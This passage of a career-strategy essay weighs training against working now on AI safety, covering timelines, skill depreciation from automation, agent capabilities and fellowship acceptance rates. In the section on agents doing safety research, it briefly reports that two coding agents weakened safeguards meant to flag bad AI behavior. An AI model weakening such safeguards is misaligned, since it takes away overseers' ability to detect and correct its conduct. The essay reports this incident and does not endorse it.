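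Most of that difference comes from the two hurdles about values and reflection, which are also the hardest to estimate. If Taylor and MacAskill had used the same figures for both dates on those two hurdles, the future would be worth only 4 to 6 percent more if AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027. Taylor called several of her numbers "illegible guesses." The calculation also assumes that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one. Someone who thinks any free and peaceful future would be very good would give the last two hurdles less weight, and would need only slightly more risk reduction in the 2027 scenario to favor working on that scenario.

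The comparison with 2045 is even weaker. Taylor's inputs for that year multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Correcting this reduces her estimate of 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93 percent to about 75 percent.

Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or estimating on another day, could easily have led them to rate the future highest on short timelines. Before the exercise, they had thought it would probably be highest on long ones. They consider their numbers less important than the general point that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what follows. They didn't estimate how much takeover risk anyone could actually reduce by each date. Readers have to estimate that themselves, and given the argument from neglect, the amount could easily differ between dates by more than a factor of 1.5.

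One reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the note's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed it and thought the community significantly neglected medium and long timelines. A commenter on Ord's March 2026 essay disagreed with some of the note's conclusions. This commenter gave a 50 percent chance of full automation of AI R&D within five years and thought most people should focus on short timelines. They expected such work to remain useful if AI came later, and doubted, without much confidence, that work on improving the future has more leverage on long timelines. Another reader replied that planning for short timelines can do harm if AI comes late, because companies have used the prospect of early AI to justify pushing the technology forward.

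The commenter's objection mostly affects the advice to aim for 2045. On preventing a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill already think some experienced people should concentrate on 2027.

### A researcher, a student and a donor

The same reasoning can lead the graduate and an experienced safety researcher to opposite conclusions. Suppose the researcher does five units of useful work a year and the graduate does one. A year of training would add 0.2 units to the researcher's output and one unit to the graduate's in each of the eight years from 2028 to 2035. Work counts 4.3 times as much in the 2027 scenario because the problem is more neglected, and preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 1.5 times as much as preventing one in 2027 because of what follows.

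| How she spends the next year | Researcher | Graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the 2027 scenario | 5 × 4.3 = 21.5 | 1 × 4.3 = 4.3 |
| Training for the 2035 scenario | 0.2 × 8 × 1.5 = 2.4 | 1 × 8 × 1.5 = 12 |

The graduate should train unless she thinks AI is nearly three times as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035. The researcher should work unless she thinks 2035 is about nine times as likely as 2027. These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that work for 2027 would be useless in 2035. If the graduate's work kept its value, it would add 1.5 in the later scenario, but she should still train if the two dates were equally likely.

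The 2027 scenario has become harder to influence since Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January. Almost two years remained before the scenario's deadline then, and about 13 months remain now. A researcher who already works with a leading company may still be able to change how it tests its systems, but one who would first have to change jobs and win her colleagues' trust might not.

The graduate could prepare for 2035 without taking a doctorate. If she knew that her work would stop mattering at the end of that year, she would have nine years left. If her output would otherwise stay constant, five years of training would have to raise her later output by 125 percent to break even, while two years would have to raise it by only 29 percent. She could spend those two years on a short course and a demanding job, and choose the doctorate only if she thought transformative AI was quite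 likely to arrive after 2035.

The best date for a donor to aim for depends partly on how much she has to give. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that the field could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, because it would run out of people able to do the work. A donor with $100,000 doesn't face that limit, and could pay for work that an established team would otherwise have to drop. Someone with a very large fortune has more reason to aim for about 2035. If progress is slow enough once AI can do safety research, she might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do it, without having to recruit and train people.

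A donor aiming for 2035 doesn't have to save all her money until then, since new organizations need years of funding to become effective. Savings can also disappear. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* puts the money committed to effective altruist causes in 2021 at $46 billion, of which $16.5 billion came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the next year. Keeping her savings in today's leading AI companies adds another risk. Taylor and MacAskill think those companies are more likely to lose value or fall behind if timelines are long, so she could have the least money in the scenario she was saving for.

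## Whether AI will erode the skills people build today

Skills can lose their value before a person uses them. The work she trained for may no longer be needed, or AI may become able to do it as well as she can.

Suppose the graduate spends three years learning to test one kind of AI model. If companies switch to models that work differently, her tests may no longer reveal much. If they keep the same kind of model but AI agents learn to run the tests for a few dollars, the tests are still useful, but nobody needs her to run them. Her training is wasted in both cases, though the field is better off in the second because the testing still gets done and she can do other work. She can protect herself against a change of model by learning methods that work on many kinds, but this helps less against agents, which may learn those methods too.

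### A skill that loses a fifth of its value each year

Depreciation is economists' term for a gradual loss of value. A skill that depreciates by 20 percent a year keeps 80 percent of its value after one year, 64 percent after two and about a third after five.

That is enough to reverse the result of the 80,000 Hours example, in which a year of preparation slightly increased the total work done over five years. The trained person's advantage shrinks from 30 percent to 24, then 19, then 15, so she does the equivalent of 4.9 years of work, less than the five she would have done without training. To be worth the year, the training would have to make her 34 percent more productive at the start, compared with 25 percent if her advantage didn't shrink.

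The hazard model can also include depreciation. If the hazard rate is r and the skill depreciates at rate δ, a boost that starts at b adds an expected b/(r + δ) years of work once she has finished training, instead of b/r. The break-even boost is therefore (r + δ)/r times as large as before. If the boost shrinks by a fifth each year, δ is about 0.22.

| Median for transformative AI | Boost needed from five years of training, no depreciation | With 20% depreciation a year |
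|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 138% | 315% |
| 10 years | 41% | 175% |
| 20 years | 19% | 141% |

Skill depreciation matters most to people who expect transformative AI late, because they were counting on decades of use. For someone whose median estimate is 20 years away, a doctorate would have to improve her work by a fifth to be worthwhile if her skills kept their value, but more than double it if they depreciate. People with long timelines therefore still have to consider how ordinary AI progress will affect their skills before transformative AI arrives.

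No skill loses value this steadily, and AI will probably replace only part of what she learns. If half of her boost depreciates and the other half lasts, the figure for a ten-year median falls from 175 percent to 67 percent. Skills learned in a job depreciate too, but she can use them right away, when they are worth the most.

### How automation can make a worker more valuable

AI can also raise the value of a skill by taking over the work that goes with it. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), Todd gives the example of bank tellers. As cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose. The tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

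Teller employment peaked in 2008 and has since declined, which Todd attributes to online banking, though that year's financial crisis may have contributed. Todd also tends to overstate the figures. He says employment rose for two decades, but judging by his own dates, the rise lasted a little over 15 years. He told Qureshi that cash machines halved the staff of a branch, but his earlier figures show a 38 percent drop. Even with these corrections, teller employment rose while machines did part of the job and fell when technology did most of it.

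Radiologists seem to be in the earlier stage. Todd told Qureshi that their employment is up, despite years of predictions that AI would replace them, and that they earn about $500,000 a year on average in the United States. He thinks this is because they spend only about a third of their time analyzing images. If AI did all of that instantly, a radiologist could handle 50 percent more patients, but Todd thinks the real gain is 20 or 30 percent. Hospitals might also order more scans if scans became cheaper. High pay is weak evidence for his explanation, though, because long training and licensing also keep radiologists scarce.

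If AI could do the whole job, employers would have no reason to hire anyone for it. Todd describes a model from Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold by 2037, as people concentrate on the tasks machines cannot yet do, and then collapse once machines can do those too. If 1 percent of tasks always need a person, wages in the model never collapse. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why people cannot infer that their skills will keep gaining value from the fact that they are gaining value now.

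An average for the whole economy is also a poor guide to any one profession. If AI companies automate their own research within a few years, as some forecasts suggest, safety researchers could reach the end of this curve while nurses and electricians are still near the beginning.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for the effect of the tasks that still need humans, because AI has advanced furthest there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

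Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 percent more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this far below 1 means that more of one adds little without more of the other. If the two count equally at some stage of production, doubling AI's output alone would raise that stage's total output by 21 percent, and increasing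 it without limit would raise the total by only 26 percent.

On these estimates, the graduate's ability to write code is losing value, while her ability to review it and decide what to release is gaining value. But the study was not a randomized experiment, does not cover software that companies build for internal use, and measures quality only indirectly. It also appeared in May 2026, and if newer agents can review code reliably, the human bottleneck will move again, perhaps to deciding what to build.

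### Entry-level jobs

New workers have had less time to learn the parts of a job that AI cannot do. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to show that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers after generative AI spread. The result held when they controlled for shocks to particular firms.

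Other studies also find worse job outcomes for beginners, but little effect on employment overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment. It also cites US data in which employment in jobs exposed to AI held steady or rose for older workers but fell for younger ones, and a British study in which heavily exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

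Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the main objection in its title. If these jobs were already getting worse before late 2022, AI chatbots cannot be the whole explanation. Todd suggests another cause for the decline in software jobs, which is that companies hired heavily after the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose. Controlling for shocks to particular firms would not fully account for this if companies everywhere cut junior programmers first.

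The most recent evidence is inconclusive. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) examines payrolls in 72 US industries and finds no decline linked to AI exposure by early 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, but no faster than in the previous few years, and new workplaces more than replaced those jobs. According to the paper, industry payrolls would look the same whether AI had no effect or a slow one. A slow effect should appear first in the hiring of beginners, which is where Brynjolfsson's group found it.

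The kind of work that beginners do may matter more than their age. In a survey experiment, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), employers said how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Each employer was randomly assigned to read about either complex junior tasks or standard ones, such as data maintenance and simple research. According to the paper's subtitle, task complexity reduces automation risk. Employers' stated plans are a weaker guide than their actual hiring, but a graduate comparing two offers could ask which job is less routine.

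None of these studies covers AI safety organizations, which are few and whose growth depends on other factors. The findings matter more to people who plan to train elsewhere first. If *Training in the Age of AI* is right that juniors do menial work in exchange for training, an employer that can give that work to AI has less reason to hire them. Someone who plans to spend two years at a technology company before moving into safety may find such jobs scarcer than they were for the people who recommend them.

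### How much of a safety researcher's work agents can do

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks from its own researchers without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Delegated work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
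| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the figures do not mean that agents do 46 percent of a researcher's job. If researchers became better at choosing, that would account for part of the improvement since March.

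Suppose the graduate joins a team that wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest. The team has to decide what counts as dishonesty, design a test that the model cannot easily game, write the code, watch the training run, interpret the results and persuade a company to act on them. Agents can already watch most runs and write much of the experimental code. They do much worse on the code that serves models to users, which an engineer may need to change to monitor a deployed model for dangerous behavior. But agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months, so a skill at which they fail three times in four today may not stay safe from automation for the length of a degree.

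AI agents contribute least to choosing a research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, divides the work of the company's agents into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The agents were much better at fixing technical problems, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed such help. A newcomer who planned to contribute by knowing how the equipment works would now find less demand for that knowledge.

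Whether agents save a researcher time depends on how quickly she can tell whether their work is good. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46 percent of three-hour tasks and she has to redo the rest herself. If checking takes half an hour, each task takes her about 2.1 hours on average instead of three. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. If she cannot check the work at all, more than half of what she accepts will be wrong.

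Scientists elsewhere also seem to need expertise to use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise. The need for checking can grow as AI produces more. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model in October, withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

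People's advantage in judgment may not last either. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

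Some features of safety research could keep people in it longer. Computers can't check the answers to many of its questions, which makes it harder to train agents on them. Companies also have a reason to limit their reliance on agents to check other agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. Automation has also not yet reduced the amount of safety work that people do at OpenAI. The company's measure of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, which it linked to new hires, internal transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. This is one company in an exceptional year, but the economics of partial automation would predict such a rise if there is far more safety work than people to do it.

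### Which kinds of career capital last

Narrow technical skills are the most at risk from AI. Todd thinks it plausible that spending one or two months learning to code has become more valuable, because a beginner with AI can soon build useful things. He thinks years of study may have become less valuable. The same could be true of statistics and the standard methods of machine learning. A graduate needs to understand these methods well enough to notice when an agent has used the wrong one, but practice beyond that point probably adds less than it used to.

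Judgment should stay valuable longer than the ability to do routine tasks, but it is hard to acquire without doing those tasks. A researcher learns which results to distrust partly by producing bad results herself. If agents do all the routine work, a beginner may miss the experience that made senior researchers good at supervising that work. She could do some tasks by hand at first and compare her work with an agent's, although an employer in a hurry may not give her the time.

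AI seems to make management skills more valuable, since a person who can set clear goals and check progress can now direct AI agents as well as people. Todd cites evidence that competent managers of people also manage teams of AI agents better. But OpenAI's survey suggests there could be fewer people to manage. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If research teams shrink like that, fewer junior staff will get to manage people.

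AI could make a reputation more or less useful, depending on how it was earned. A well-written paper or a working program is weaker evidence of its author's skills once an agent can produce one in an afternoon. Employers may then rely more on references from people who have watched an applicant work. That would favor people already in the field over those who had hoped to prove themselves with a public portfolio.

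Connections lose value mainly when circumstances change, such as when an election replaces the officials someone knows. An AI system can find the right official and draft a letter to her, but it cannot give the sender a history of advising her well for years. Connections complement technical skill well because the same event is unlikely to destroy the value of both.

AI cannot make savings obsolete, and Todd advises people to save more in case wages eventually collapse. Savings would also let someone work unpaid for a while. But they cover less research when the work depends on AI agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices, and at that rate $10,000 would last about four days. An independent researcher does not need to match that, but access to an employer's computing power is becoming an important benefit of a job.

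### Todd's test for skills that will gain value

Todd proposes four criteria for identifying skills that AI will make more valuable. He recommends skills that meet at least two, and ideally all four.

| Criterion | Economists' term | A skill or product that meets it | One that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for AI | Low substitution | Setting an organization's strategy | Routine translation |
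| Needed to deploy AI | Complementarity | Directing and auditing AI agents | Tailoring bespoke suits |
| Makes something people would use far more of | Elastic demand | Cheaper taxi rides | An annual tax return |
| Hard for others to learn | Inelastic supply | Specialist electrical work in data centers | Serving in a restaurant |

The tasks he considers hard for AI are messy, take a long time to show results and leave little data behind. Starting a company is an example, because it involves many choices that have no clear right answer and can't be judged for years. He uses these criteria to derive a list of skills that includes using AI to solve real problems, leadership, communication and getting things done in government. He is less sure about coding, applied mathematics and routine analysis.

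Designing safety tests for AI agents does well on all four criteria. It requires judgment about what could go wrong, becomes more necessary as companies deploy more agents, has plenty of unmet demand and takes time to learn. Summarizing research for a policy team fails at least the first criterion.

The test's weakness is that what AI finds hard changes quickly. When Todd published it in June 2025, he wrote that AI could do software tasks of about an hour but was still poor at novel conceptual insights. By Cotra's account, those tasks had grown to about 12 hours within a year. OpenAI's staff now credit an agent with some of their research insights. Todd had warned that faster progress could overturn his assessment. He advises people to stay a step or two ahead of automation instead of looking for a permanently safe job. That is easier for someone who can change what they do at work than for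 a student partway through a fixed course.

The criteria also conflict. Skills that others find hard to learn usually take the graduate a long time too, and Todd advises caution about long training. He recognizes this conflict for true expertise. He says the standard for it will keep rising as AI improves, and that people should aim for it only if they can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there.

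People may also value human work less than they say. Todd expects demand for people to remain in jobs where customers or voters want a human. When he spoke to Qureshi, he listed this "human touch" as a criterion instead of how hard a skill is to learn. But he points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding and play a recording because it costs so much less. Similarly, a government that wants people to make its decisions could settle for an official who approves whatever an AI system recommends.

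The criteria predict which skills the market will pay more for, but a safety researcher's most useful skill may be one that nobody pays much for. Todd gives the example of hosting bespoke tea tastings for the newly rich, which would be hard for AI and in growing demand but would do nothing for safety.

Over a short career horizon, a skill's current value matters more than whether that value is rising or falling, so a skill that is losing value can still be the better choice. Todd told Qureshi that it made little sense for a student who could go into consulting to retrain as a plumber, because consulting still pays so much more. Suppose one skill is worth 100 a year and loses 10 percent annually, while another is worth 40 and gains 10 percent. The second overtakes the first only after about four and a half years. Over five years, the first yields about 410 in total and the second about 244.

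### Learning faster with AI

AI also makes skills quicker to learn. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind and has mentored 50 junior researchers, told Wiblin that anyone trying to enter a field without language models was making a mistake. He thought the models helped people reach the frontier of research much faster than they could have four years earlier.

Nanda found that many people used language models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper cannot easily tell whether she has understood it. He recommends that she ask for exercises instead, or explain the paper in her own words and have the model point out what she missed. Because models tend to flatter, he also suggests telling them that a friend wrote the draft and wants brutally honest criticism. His evidence is his own experience and that of the people he has taught, so it doesn't measure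 how much time a learner saves.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps people more with starting work than with finishing it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a study in which AI helped everyone brainstorm equally well, but workers whose skills were far from the subject did 13 percent worse than experts at doing the work. Nanda thought models did junior-level work well and expert-level work badly. They have since become much better at expert work, which makes them better teachers, but a model that works as well as a junior researcher can also replace one.

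Faster learning weakens the case for long preparation, but not for all preparation. Suppose the graduate has five years left and expects a course to make her 40 percent more productive. She should skip it if it takes two years, but take it if a good AI tutor lets her finish in one, because only the shorter course would raise her productivity enough to make up for the time spent studying.

Improvements in AI tutoring could also be a reason to learn some things later. If tutors keep improving, a technique that takes six months to master today might take three in two years, and someone who waits would not have to keep the skill up in between. She could start work with what she already knows and learn each new method when a project needs it. Waiting would not suit subjects she needs in order to recognize a good project.

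Everyone else can use the same tutors, so employers will see more applicants who have the basic skills. That is good for AI safety, but it means each hire makes less difference, since a rejected applicant could have done nearly the same work. The graduate would stand out more through things that AI does not help people gain much faster, such as a colleague's trust or the experience of seeing a long project fail. She is more likely to get those by working with other people than by studying alone.

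## How quickly newcomers can get in and contribute

The graduate already has an offer of work with experienced colleagues. Most people who want to work on AI safety don't have one, so deciding to start now helps only if somebody hires them soon. Advisers at 80,000 Hours think many people could get hired within a few months, but people who have tried often describe a much longer search.

### The three-month plan

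Todd estimates that people could enter the field in a couple of months, and Qureshi summarizes Todd's plan for doing so. A newcomer starts with 11 readings on AI and a course from BlueDot, which offers free introductions to AI safety. She then decides whether she is better suited to operations, to communications and policy, or to technical research. She asks people at the organizations she hopes to join what she could do in the next three months to become the best candidate. She also applies widely and completes a sample project that employers can judge.

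Todd recommends a longer guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months. Beard tells readers to do a couple of dozen hours of background reading, until they can discuss the field's main problems for half an hour with someone who works on them. At the half hour a day he suggests, this would take about seven weeks. He also advises them to use weekend projects to find out which work suits them, and to publish what they make. He suggests that about a quarter of their applications go to dream jobs and half to the roles they are mainly aiming for. Some of the rest can go to safer jobs outside AI safety where they would spend a year learning something useful.

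Beard warns that people with little direct experience of the work they want may need one of those safer jobs first. His three-month estimate is therefore plausible for an experienced accountant or programmer who has to learn about AI safety and find an opening. Someone who still has to learn accounting or programming will need longer, even with an AI tutor.

Beard's main evidence is that almost everyone he has advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. He doesn't report how many people followed them and didn't find work. If 95 of 100 people who found jobs had followed the steps, and so had 950 of 1,000 people who found none, those who followed them would have been no more likely to find a job than those who didn't. Most of the hiring managers he has spoken to endorse similar advice. That is better evidence that the advice helps, but not that it works in three months.

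*How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to allow about a year for learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. The late-career switcher who spent about 740 hours on the move also took about a year. These are individual impressions too, but someone deciding how much to save before leaving a job would be safer planning for a year than for three months.

### Ziegler, Polk and the people who didn't get in

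Daniel Ziegler studied for six weeks before he joined OpenAI's safety team, which is less time than even Beard's guide suggests. But he could already code, and his adviser, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, while many applicants today don't know the people reading their applications. Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so this happened about six years ago or more, when the field was much smaller.

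Rashida Polk took up to two years to move from nursing to technology policy, and her health care experience was directly relevant to hearings about a pandemic. Her case is weak evidence of how quickly a 22-year-old could contribute, or how quickly a nurse could contribute to AI work, where she would have less relevant knowledge.

80,000 Hours advertises its advising service with another quick success. An adviser introduced someone to the chief of staff at SaferAI, an AI safety organization, who encouraged the person to apply for a new job there. The person had the job within a few weeks of the introduction, not counting any earlier preparation.

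Such accounts rarely include people who fail to get in. In *Career advice*, a coding bootcamp graduate says they had used Python full-time for about a year, taken a well-known machine learning course and spoken to an 80,000 Hours adviser. Although this person, like Ziegler, could program, had studied the subject and had asked for advice, a training camp for safety engineers and a local computer science master's program both turned them down.

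An adviser who had spoken to 300 people could publish 15 success stories even if 95 percent of those people had failed to get into AI safety work. The stories would show that it is possible to move into the field quickly, but to find out how likely it is, the adviser would have to follow everyone who started trying in a given month, including those who gave up.

### How many applicants get places

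The usual first step in research is a fellowship, which lasts a few months and is supervised by an experienced mentor. One of the largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which takes about 120 fellows per round. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
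| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 24% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Policy was no easier to enter than technical research. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 445 who chose policy and strategy, 17 got an offer (3.8 percent), compared with 107 of the 1,683 who chose empirical research (6.4 percent). Competition has also grown, with completed applications rising from 878 to 2,210 over three rounds, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, accepts around 3 percent of applicants and estimates that similar programs accept 1 to 5 percent.

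An applicant with an independent 3 percent chance at every program would need to apply to 23 programs to have an even chance of at least one offer. Real chances are neither equal nor independent, so a strong applicant needs far fewer attempts and a weak one may never succeed.

She can learn little from a single rejection about which kind she is. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated the fellows. Only people who got in received ratings, so applications may separate the strongest candidates from the weakest better than these figures suggest. Returning applicants did better than first-time ones, mostly because more of them passed the early stages.

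MATS set a deadline of June 7, 2026 for its autumn round, and its summer program lasted 12 weeks. At that length, even a successful applicant would spend roughly half a year on the fellowship route before starting a permanent job.

### What fellows do afterward

Outcomes look very good for people who get into fellowships. MATS reports that 80 percent of the fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10 percent have co-founded active AI safety startups. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs and estimated that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in the field. Anthropic says that more than 35 percent of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. Courses are much easier to get into, but their reported outcomes are weaker. BlueDot claims that 25 percent of its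 graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, according to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki.

The 80 percent figure is for MATS alumni, so applicants can't take it as their own chance of a career in AI safety. If 80 percent of the 126 people with offers from MATS stayed in the field, that would be about 100 people, or one in 22 applicants. Some of the other applicants will get in by another route, but the alumni figures don't count them.

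The figures also don't show how much the fellowships helped, because programs choose people who already look likely to succeed, and many of them might have found jobs anyway. MATS could learn more by following the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, who had impressed at least one mentor's team almost as much as those with offers. If most of them were working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would have made less difference than the alumni figures suggest.

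Clay included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he judged who worked in AI safety quickly and without a formal definition. He found that 11 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship, with a higher rate of 20 percent at ERA, a program based in Cambridge. One fellowship had not been enough for these people to complete their move into AI safety. He also estimated that about 30 people in his data were working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

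MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 123 responses, mostly from people who had stayed in touch and done well, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. Asked how the program had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A résumé or reference helps an employer identify a good candidate, but when there is only one vacancy, it may just move the job from one capable applicant to another.

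The field may not have enough jobs for everyone it is training. A 2025 count of AI safety organizations found about 1,100 full-time staff, up from 400 three years earlier, and 600 of the 1,100 did technical work. The count missed many people who do safety work in universities and elsewhere, and Todd's figure of under 10,000 is consistent with a much larger field. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

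*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If 80 percent of them stayed, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a year, more than the total in the 2025 count. The gain would be smaller because some people attend two programs. But unless the 2025 count left out a great many jobs, a large share of this year's fellows will not find one in the field.

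### What employers say they lack

Employers report a shortage of experienced candidates rather than interested ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organizations working on AGI described their hiring needs. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical teams lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar shortage of people who can lead work independently.

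*AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 post, found no obvious shortage of motivated juniors in operations, management and similar work, but too few senior people with experience outside the field. The post is based mainly on seven interviews and one written response from people at AI safety organizations.

These samples are small, and the organizations know one another, but job advertisements show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight organizations on June 17. Only 6 percent, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46 percent had senior titles. Many of the other advertisements did not indicate how much experience was required, so some of those jobs may have been open to beginners.

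*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common skill, at 43 percent of postings, but fewer than 9 percent of the 349 leadership roles listed research as a main requirement, and more than half required management. Information security was the most common requirement at AI companies, at 49 percent of postings.

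What a newcomer can do soon depends on what she could already do before she became interested in AI.

| Work | With no relevant experience | With the skill but little knowledge of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Research under someone else's direction | Usually needs a fellowship or strong projects first | Strong software engineers can apply now |
| Leading research | Years away | Possible for someone who has led similar research |
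| Policy | Usually needs one to three years in policy first | A course or fellowship may be enough |
| Communications | Can start publishing at once to build a record | A course or fellowship may be enough |
| Finance and law | Needs professional training | Can often start without knowing the field |
| Running programs | Possible for someone who knows the field well | Needs to learn how the field works |
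| Chief of staff or head of operations | Years away | In demand, but employers also want commitment to the mission |

The advice to software engineers comes from 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which says they can apply for some research posts even without a background in machine learning. It describes a doctorate from a top department as preparation for leading research. Grantmaking is harder to place in the table because 80,000 Hours recommends gaining experience in a field before giving out money in it, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a grantmaker hired soon after graduate school. Funders seem willing to train young people because experienced people are hard to find.

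Employers also disagree about how quickly an experienced outsider can learn what she needs to know. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks. A commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring, because people in the field have very different views of the problem and a newcomer can easily think she understands them when she doesn't. The estimate of weeks is most believable for an accountant, who needs to understand little of this. A head of operations needs to understand much more because she has to decide which projects deserve staff.

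### Why organizations don't hire more juniors

Someone who quits her job to enter AI safety now may spend the next year being rejected. Nick (2026) argues in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that positions attracting hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials do not look neglected. If organizations believed they had only five to ten years, he would expect them to hire as technology companies did during the pandemic, expanding quickly and training people who were not a perfect fit.

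Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that many applicants with good credentials lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. He also thought Nick underestimated how hard it is for an organization to absorb new people. The interviews by MATS support his second point. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, even if there is money to hire more. Organizations therefore choose people who need little help, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Some found a three-month fellowship too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently.

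Nick accepted that growth was hard, but said funders should therefore spend more on managers and training. That is a good answer to Barnes, although it will take time to work because new managers need experience too. Another commenter compared the recruitment campaign to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after serving 50 people, which will annoy the customers who drove across town even if the dish is delicious.

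The field can have too many applicants and too few workers at the same time. METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, according to Qureshi's summary of Todd's interview. A newcomer who can run one of those projects herself would increase the number that get done, but one who needs a METR researcher's time might not.

Waiting may not make entry easier for juniors. Technical organizations currently want people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research, which a talented newcomer can learn to do. But the organizations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, as AI does more of that work. Someone who wants such a job has a reason to apply soon. If she trains first, her training should prepare her to choose research problems or supervise others.

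### Other ways in

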